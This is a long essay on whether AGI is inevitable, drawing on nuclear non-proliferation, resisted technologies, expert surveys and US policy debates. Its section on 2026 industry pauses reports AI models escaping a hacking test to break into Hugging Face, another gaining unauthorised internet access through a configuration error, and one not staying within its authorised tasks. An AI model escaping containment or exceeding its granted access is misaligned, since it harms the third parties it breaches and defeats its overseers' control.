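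Germany was barely competing to build an atomic bomb. Its army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the remaining research stayed small. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project only because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos that December, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the first bomb in July and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

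The project went on because it had acquired other purposes. The war with Japan continued, officials expected the bomb to strengthen their hand against the Soviet Union, and they would have found it hard to justify spending $2 billion without producing a weapon. Many scientists also wanted to know if it would work. This supports step 4 in one respect, because a project begun out of fear of a rival can continue after the fear has gone. But it also shows how a mistaken belief that a rival is racing can start a real race. The Soviet Union, whose spies had told it about the American project, tested its own bomb in 1949.

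After the Second World War, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work arguing that a disruptive technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, though most fail. It also cites a warning that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

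Attempts to limit the bomb's spread went much better. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The number has grown from four then to nine today. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. American security guarantees, the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, export controls and cost all helped.

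Counting South Africa, ten states completed a bomb, so about 70% of these programmes ended without one. That is an impressive rate for a weapon that promises national survival. Unfortunately for anyone hoping to prevent AGI, the chance that everybody abstains is much lower than the chance that any one country does. Suppose five developers could each build AGI, and each independently has a 70% chance of holding back. The chance that all five do is

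0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

If five states could each build a technology and each has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is only 59%, assuming they decide independently. Real decisions are not independent. A treaty or a shared scare can lead all five to hold back together, which raises the figure, while a race can lead all five to proceed. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is therefore good evidence that agreements can restrain states, but it gives little reason to think the first builder can be stopped.

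### Counting the technologies that nobody built

Some writers argue that restraint is common but overlooked. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies whose research or use seems to have been drastically slowed by worries about safety or ethics, including genetically modified food, fracking and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, she writes, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures refused human cloning without a binding agreement, even though she thinks it could have made them more competitive.

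Grace also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year and nobody was trying to prevent penicillin. An incentive that takes eleven years to produce a serious attempt at a life-saving drug is too weak to support a claim of inevitability. Penicillin was eventually developed, though, so the example may show only that a technology can be delayed by eleven years.

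She thinks that people who dismiss a slowdown assume that if nobody can stall AI forever, nobody can stall it at all. This is a fair criticism of much of the debate, but it does not apply to Bostrom's more careful completion conjecture, which allows for any length of delay.

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, has tried to study such cases systematically through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. This definition excludes Concorde, which airlines rejected largely because it lost money. By late 2023 the group had investigated three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

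In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards rarely allow them, and the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The group attributes this caution partly to incentives, because officials get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for preventing something good.

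Geoengineering that uses reflective particles to cool the planet could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Opponents say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, though that is partly because they stop the research. But the taboo on studying it weakened quickly after the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

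All these lists have a serious selection problem. AI Impacts looks specifically for cases of restraint, by brainstorming, asking people and searching what others have written. Maas has compiled a longlist of about 160 candidates and says that many need much more investigation. Even if all 160 were confirmed, the rate of restraint would depend on how many comparable technologies people could have built, and nobody knows that number or even how to count technologies. The rate would be 16% if the total were 1,000, but 0.16% if it were 100,000.

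Many candidates may also have failed for ordinary reasons, such as losing to a better technology, and those failures are not evidence that people can resist a good one. Maas suggests that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because Americans saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries of the time were heavy and held little energy, which is enough to explain much of the result.

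There is a bias in the other direction too. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while proposals that nobody carried out become footnotes. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built. When a state gives up a technology, historians may assume afterwards that it would never have worked. Nobody has measured either bias, so the lists can show that restraint happens but not how likely it is.

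### Does AI pay too well to resist?

The usual reply to these examples is that AI offers its builders far more than they could have gained from cloning or Concorde. AI Impacts accepts much of this. It says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is uncertainty over who would have captured the gains. More nuclear power would have made society healthier, but no electricity company could charge for the cleaner air, whereas an AI company can charge its customers directly. In a discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one contributor adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, much faster than with a reactor.

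Maas names other features that made restraint easier in the past and that AI mostly lacks. Some abandoned technologies needed long development, with an uncertain reward and nothing useful to sell along the way. With others, a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked the idea from the start. Human cloning had no profitable intermediate stage, but AI developers sell each model while they build the next, so they can approach AGI without having to justify a purely speculative project.

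*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the most ambitious version of the economic argument. It considers AI that could multiply output tenfold and finds few precedents for regulating such a technology, because hardly any have existed. The closest examples are farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England tried and failed to keep its textile technology from reaching other countries. It forbade skilled workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater memorized the designs, left for America in 1789 and soon had a cotton mill running in Rhode Island.

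This is good evidence that valuable techniques are hard to contain, but weaker evidence about whether countries could jointly decide to hold back. England was using the machines itself and wanted to deny them to competitors. Other countries could see the profits and had no reason to go without the machines. A government that thought AGI would endanger its own people would have its own reason to abstain.

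Grace compares building a system that would probably destroy its builder to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without an enforcement agency. She concludes that people need good information more than they need a treaty. As in the models of rivalry, this holds only when the danger looks large relative to the prize. AI is much more tempting than sand because it is already useful and only might become catastrophic.

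### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies themselves stopped some of their work. The first cause was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* relays OpenAI's account that the models had concluded Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test.

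On 7 August OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it tightened security. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays, and its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. Astra went on sale six days later.

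Anthropic also slowed down. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

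OpenAI's second pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, although OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. By then, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and said they had not verified the repairs.

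OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The cancellation had little effect on OpenAI's later releases. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. In early December he described it as the latest frontier model, more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

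These decisions are direct evidence against the idea that nobody controls the speed of AI progress. Companies under intense competition stopped profitable work when they thought it was unsafe, though they resumed within weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, the pauses delayed progress by at most about a fifth of a doubling. In both cases the company was repairing its containment so that it could continue, so the pauses give little evidence about what it would do if a danger had no quick fix.

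### Asking for a speed limit

That summer 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace deliberately, but did not ask for a slowdown at that point.

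The signatories included people with the power to act on what they signed, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their views differed. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. More than a thousand insiders signed, treating the speed of AI as something people could choose but agreeing that no single company could safely set it alone.

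The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above some capability level is developed in a given place. Such a policy could change the date of AGI by years without changing how likely it is to arrive. The distinction between delaying AGI and preventing it matters because supporters of a slowdown and supporters of a ban often cite the same events.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down.

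A second part followed on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. This is a stronger example of restraint than OpenAI's pauses because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong with the new model.

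Amodei also wants a legal limit on how soon AI models can help build their successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to develop future ones, except for safety research. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

Such a rule would matter most if AI research became very fast. Suppose that one generation of models takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total for any number of generations is less than

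6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

A 90-day wait between generations would add about 27 months to the time needed for ten generations, bringing the total to about 39 months. The rule would turn runaway acceleration into roughly steady progress. It would not impose a ceiling, so a developer that kept going would still reach the tenth generation.

Other companies did not wait for Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that legal limits would let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. Legal limits can have that effect, which is a reason to worry about who benefits from a slowdown but is not evidence that a slowdown would fail.

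China might gain less from an American delay than people usually assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already succeeded and sometimes obtain chips or secrets illegally. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to learn from. The delay would protect the American lead less if American companies also stopped development, because Chinese companies could continue on their own, though more slowly. It would also protect the lead less if spies could reach unreleased models.

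A lasting halt would need much more than any company has yet done. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement for one and cites arms-control precedents for its articles, but cautions that a precedent shows only that governments can implement a measure, not that the measure will work.

Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, because its benefits are great and because he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop developing it if the company lost that belief. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei would refuse even that, then Anthropic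 continues partly because he wants AGI, and its decision to continue is poor evidence that nobody could stop.

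## What surveys and survey experiments find

Pollsters have asked thousands of AI researchers when they expect AGI. The predicted dates are poor evidence that AGI is coming, because people who think it will never arrive have no date to contribute, but journalists often report them as proof. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* calls AGI "a matter of when, not if", citing the firm AIMultiple's analysis of about 8,600 predictions.

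### Whether bigger models would be enough

The figure sceptics cite most often comes from a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, conducted for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Salvaggio quotes the report's finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

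Salvaggio uses this figure to argue that most researchers do not think AGI is imminent, but the question was about a method, not a date. A researcher could think that bigger versions of today's models will never lead to AGI and still expect somebody to find the missing idea next year. Some researchers seem to think this way. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have said both.

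The AAAI sample also leans towards universities. The Decoder reports that 67% of respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that only 19% worked for companies. This probably raised the share of sceptics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The company researchers see unreleased models, but they also have money and careers at stake. Salvaggio points out that people who doubt AGI is possible or desirable rarely train to build it, so the companies' staff are a skewed sample too.

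The 76% figure is therefore decent evidence against the simplest form of the third step, that continuing with current methods will lead to AGI. It doesn't count against Kurzweil's view that new methods will take over.

### "Think feasibility, not adoption"

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys asking researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences when machines will outperform people at everything. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), describe the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compare them with the first, from 2016. They define high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than people. They asked other respondents when machines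 would be able to take over every occupation.

The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its results. With these included, the combined forecasts reach 50% in the following years.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
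| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns were 56 years apart in 2024, although they should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ. Another change of wording makes a large difference too. In 2023, respondents who were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance by fixed years, such as 20 years ahead, implied 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing how widely individual researchers disagree. That is better than quoting 2042 alone, though averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't explain why they differ.

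AI Impacts has taken more care than most pollsters to avoid attracting only people with strong views. Its *FAQ* explains that it writes to every author it can find, keeps the invitation vague and pays people to respond. The response rate was still only 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023 and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. The sample also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Both gaps probably make the combined forecast date too late. Who becomes an AI researcher may bias the date the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field.

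None of this has much bearing on whether AGI is inevitable, because the questions leave out whether anyone will stop it. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and had to "think feasibility, not adoption". For individual tasks, Grace and colleagues defined feasible to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether it would. If every government permanently banned advanced AI in 2040, and laboratories could have built a machine that met the definition in 2042 but obeyed the ban, a researcher who had predicted 2042 would still have been right.

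The statistical method used by Grace and colleagues also assumes that machines will eventually outperform people. They fit a gamma distribution to each researcher's three answers, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. The total probability in a gamma distribution is always 100%, so every fitted curve eventually rises towards 100%. If a researcher gives machines a 30% chance of outperforming people within 20 years, a 60% chance within 50 years, and no further chance after that, her fitted curve will still climb past 60%. The method can place her doubts in the distant future, but it can't record a 40% chance of never. This does little harm to estimates for the next few decades, but it means that the curve's eventual rise to 100% is not a finding.

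### Eighty per cent by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a question that allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives. It surveys a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The 277 experts who answered its second round of questions were 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry (*Wave 2*, 2025). The panel is broader than the AI Impacts sample but less technical, and the institute chose its members.

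The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters gave a median 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey, conducted in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

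The institute then asked when this would happen if it did happen before 2100. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. A news report that experts "expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the "if". Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 80% puts it back:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
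| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date that headlines would use. (The result is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

The typical expert's estimate of 80% is high enough to contradict the view that AGI is science fiction. It also leaves a 20% chance that the panel will not recognise AGI this century, which is hard to reconcile with calling AGI inevitable. That 20% covers technical failure, war, a ban, and a future in which somebody builds AGI but the panel can't agree that it qualifies.

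Forecasts about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected an earlier report after a blogger criticised it. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and had presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ greatly, since an expert who was certain that progress would be slow would still answer 23% if she expected 23% of her colleagues to misjudge it. The question about 2100 does ask for a probability, but it is still the probability of agreement.

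Even a perfectly worded forecast of AGI's arrival would not show whether the forecaster thought it inevitable. Imagine two experts who both give 80%. The first thinks there is a 10% chance of an effective international ban, and would put AGI's chances at 8% with the ban and 88% without it:

0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 88% = 80%

Suppose two experts both give AGI an 80% chance, but only the second would give the same answer if governments banned it. The second believes that policy makes no difference, and her remaining doubt is about the technology. To tell the two apart, a pollster would have to ask each of them for the chance of AGI with a ban and the chance without one. The closer an expert's two answers are, the closer the expert is to believing that AGI is inevitable.

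### How earlier forecasts did

Experts in recent surveys have mostly underestimated short-term AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest METR time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before that survey closed.

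Researchers have also been too optimistic, judging by their own later forecasts. In 2016 they predicted when AI would be able to do various tasks, and later surveys repeated 18 of those questions. Grace and colleagues report that the newer forecasts gave later dates than the 2016 ones for 15 of the 18.

The date by which researchers expect AI to outperform people at every task has moved earlier in each new survey, by one year, then 13, then five. This pattern alone doesn't prove a bias, because three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time if earlier and later revisions were equally likely. It is also a weak reason to expect the next survey to move the date earlier again, as some people do, because researchers who could foresee that revision should already have made it. The missed benchmark forecasts are better evidence that experts underestimate progress,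 but only over a year or two and on tasks with checkable answers.

The median forecast hides wide disagreement among experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives an example from the institute's panel, which was asked how likely AI is to solve or substantially help to solve, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The median was 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and a government that relied on it would be planning for a view that many of the experts reject.

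### Who wants AI to slow down

Expecting AGI does not make researchers want it sooner. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower pace and 29% the current pace. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. The same researchers gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so many of them saw a serious danger but did not want to slow down.

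By October 2026, nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the most advanced systems. That looks like an increase since 2024, but the question was different from the one asked then, and with 103 respondents the margin of error is more than nine percentage points. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This figure is not directly comparable either, because it includes support for stopping.

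The AAAI respondents were less divided about whether AGI should be the goal. Salvaggio reports that 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. This counts against the claim that the whole field is determined to build AGI. But it would take only one developer to build it, so the majority's preference matters only if it affects employers or governments.

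The American public is more worried. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it would probably become too advanced for humans to control. Among people who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful, but someone can find a chatbot useful and still fear what its successors will do. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2026 that 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of its experts.

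Voters also seem less persuaded than officials by the argument that China will build AGI anyway. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 65% of Americans said US companies should pace AI development even if China did not agree to a common speed. In the same poll, 83% favoured regulating or slowing AI, but that figure combines two policies and could include people who want labels on AI-generated videos and no change in the speed of research. The 65% is more informative because the question included the main objection to slowing down. However, respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster this, and they might answer differently after a campaign about Chinese weapons.

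### Whether belief changes what people want

These polls can't show that believing in AGI changes anyone's policy views. People who expect AGI soon differ from others in age, education, politics and profession, and any of these might explain their policy views. In a survey experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups should be alike except for the information they are given, and then compare the groups' answers.

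Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) describes three survey experiments with American workers. Zhang told some of them how automation was affecting jobs and what effects experts expected in future. This information made them more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang had suspected that workers blamed foreigners for job losses that machines had caused, and that correcting this mistake would change which policies they supported.

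In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Zhang later gave Americans forecasts that very advanced AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to support for retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income, which suggests that urgency has little effect on views of these policies.

A null result in an experiment of ordinary size does not rule out a small effect. Suppose researchers compare two groups of 600 people, and about half of each group supports a policy. If the message changes support by eight percentage points, they have about a four in five chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. If it changes support by three points, which could decide a close referendum, they have less than a one in five chance. The experiments therefore count against the claim that news of coming automation greatly changes people's politics,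 but not against a modest effect.

How a message describes automation may matter more than the forecast it contains. Karen Jeffrey's *Automation and the future of work* (2021) reports an experiment in which the rhetoric around automation shaped how people's policy preferences responded. This could explain why warnings alone have so little effect. A worker who learns that machines threaten her job has not learned whether anyone is to blame, whether the result is unfair or whether government could do anything about it.

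In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost (2002) surveyed 288 people before the 2000 US presidential election and varied how likely a victory by George W. Bush or Al Gore appeared. They also asked 203 students about changes in tuition fees, described as more or less likely. When people cared about the outcome, they found it more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if they had not wanted it. If the same holds for AGI, telling people it is certain could make them like the idea more and resist it less.

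Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) suggests that expecting a change only partly explains why people accept it. She studied a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's first inauguration. People knew each was coming, but they rationalised it more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. If arrival itself increases acceptance, a forecast of AGI in 2040 should produce less acceptance than AGI would. Bottle bans and tuition fees are also poor models for something that half of Americans think could destroy humanity. Fear might lead people to oppose AGI more strongly as it seems more likely, as members of Congress did after Alexandr Wang's post.

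None of these experiments isolates belief in inevitability. Zhang's workers learned that automation was a threat, and Menon and Zhang's readers learned when advanced AI might come, but a person can accept either and still think that governments could prevent it. An experiment on inevitability would hold the date fixed. For example, researchers could tell all participants that experts expect AGI by 2035, then tell one group that a treaty could prevent it and another that no treaty could. They would then compare the groups' support for a treaty, military AI spending and retraining. They would also need to check that the second group now believed AGI was unstoppable, because otherwise finding no difference might only mean that participants didn't believe the message.

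We would still learn little about officials from such an experiment on the public. A voter who reads one paragraph about AGI may forget it by the next day, while a minister hears the same claim for months from advisers, companies and generals, and has a party line to defend. Repetition could make the effect on officials larger, or their existing commitments could make it smaller. To a voter, the claim that nobody can stop AGI is also about what other people can do, whereas an official who accepts it is accepting a limit on her own power, which she may find convenient if she did not want to use that power.

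## How inevitability is argued in Washington

In March 2025 Ezra Klein of the New York Times published *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's AI adviser until that January. The interview is one of the clearest records of an official reasoning from steady progress in AI to the arrival of AGI, and from there to policy.

Buchanan argued from trends that had looked very clear to him in government, and he expected systems close to AGI within a few years. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he traced his confidence to 2020, when researchers described the scaling laws, the regular improvement in AI as developers use more computing power. His argument from trends covers the first three steps of the argument for inevitability. He largely assumed the fourth, that nobody can or will stop AGI. He told Klein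 that Biden's team had laid a foundation for something that was coming, and that the next administration would have to deal with it for the sake of national security and economic strength.

Buchanan wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and he could point to a firm security policy, Biden's October 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China. He expected disruption to jobs but proposed nothing as definite. Klein complained that people told him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, then became vague when he asked what to do about it, except perhaps on chips.

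Buchanan replied that someone can conclude from the lines on a graph that AGI is coming soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027. This is reasonable, since a forecaster can be sure that a hurricane will reach Florida without knowing which roads will flood. But it doesn't explain why uncertainty held back labour policy and not chip policy. Buchanan explained that difference by saying that chip controls were unusual in being "robustly good", meaning worth doing early however AI turned out.

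In the ChinaTalk interview he went further and said that the chip controls don't depend on any assumption about AGI. The government had justified them by citing other uses of the chips, such as nuclear weapons work and code-breaking. If so, the firmest policy he could point to would have made sense even if AGI never arrived, so it isn't an example of a policy that follows from believing AGI is inevitable.

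### Complaints from both sides

The AI Now Institute cites Klein's interview as evidence that governments of both parties have become the "chief enabler" of American companies racing to build AGI. It argues that AGI, as people in Washington discuss it, is too vague to dispute and supposedly powerful enough to solve anything, so it takes priority over problems that AI causes now. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the climate damage from data centres, saying that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change anyway. The institute reads this as implying that AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, so the data centres should come first.

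The institute is right that a promised benefit with no stated mechanism is hard to weigh against a measurable harm. Its claim that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse for inaction is harder to establish. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, privacy and competition as well as advanced systems, so some officials who expected AGI also acted on present harms. Talk of AGI may provide an excuse, but American governments were slow to regulate technology companies without it. Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for many years before anyone there was discussing AGI.

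Readers on an internet forum about the dangers of AI made the opposite complaint, that the government's response was far too weak. One, who doubted that AGI was close, pointed out that AI companies openly say they will overturn the balance of power. This reader argued that a government that believed them would nationalise the companies or ban the work, and that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 should prompt decisive action. Another reader answered that "the government" is too large and divided to know anything so complicated. Some officials and agencies may expect AGI while others have hardly thought about it, which would explain why a belief held in the White House led to so little action elsewhere.

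A 10% chance of something that dangerous would justify expensive precautions, but it doesn't show which ones. The government could nationalise the companies, which might get AGI built faster, or ban the work so that it isn't built. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, by a journalist who once worked for Klein, raises the same difficulty. Many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, but they don't agree on what that would mean.

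### What senators and witnesses took for granted

One interview can't show how widely officials shared Buchanan's assumptions. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a larger record, the six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted their statements and the senators' by theme, usually in passages of about three lines, and looked for assumptions that speakers shared. She identified three:

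- AI will bring tremendous benefits.
- AI is inevitable.
- American AI companies advance American values and have to stay ahead of foreign rivals, an idea she calls AI nationalism.

She shows how claims about AI's benefits can lose their qualifications. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company hoped to build tools that could one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". The computer scientist Stuart Russell did include a condition, valuing AGI at $14 quadrillion or more "if we succeed".

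Altman described two alternatives: releasing the technology gradually so that people could adjust, or building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. He didn't say that AI was inevitable, but Leach finds that assumption in the alternatives, which didn't include not building it.

At the second hearing, Blumenthal said of a possible pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules. Two of that day's three witnesses, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed a public letter asking companies to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Blumenthal was predicting how companies would behave without rules, but as a senator he was one of the few people who could help write them.

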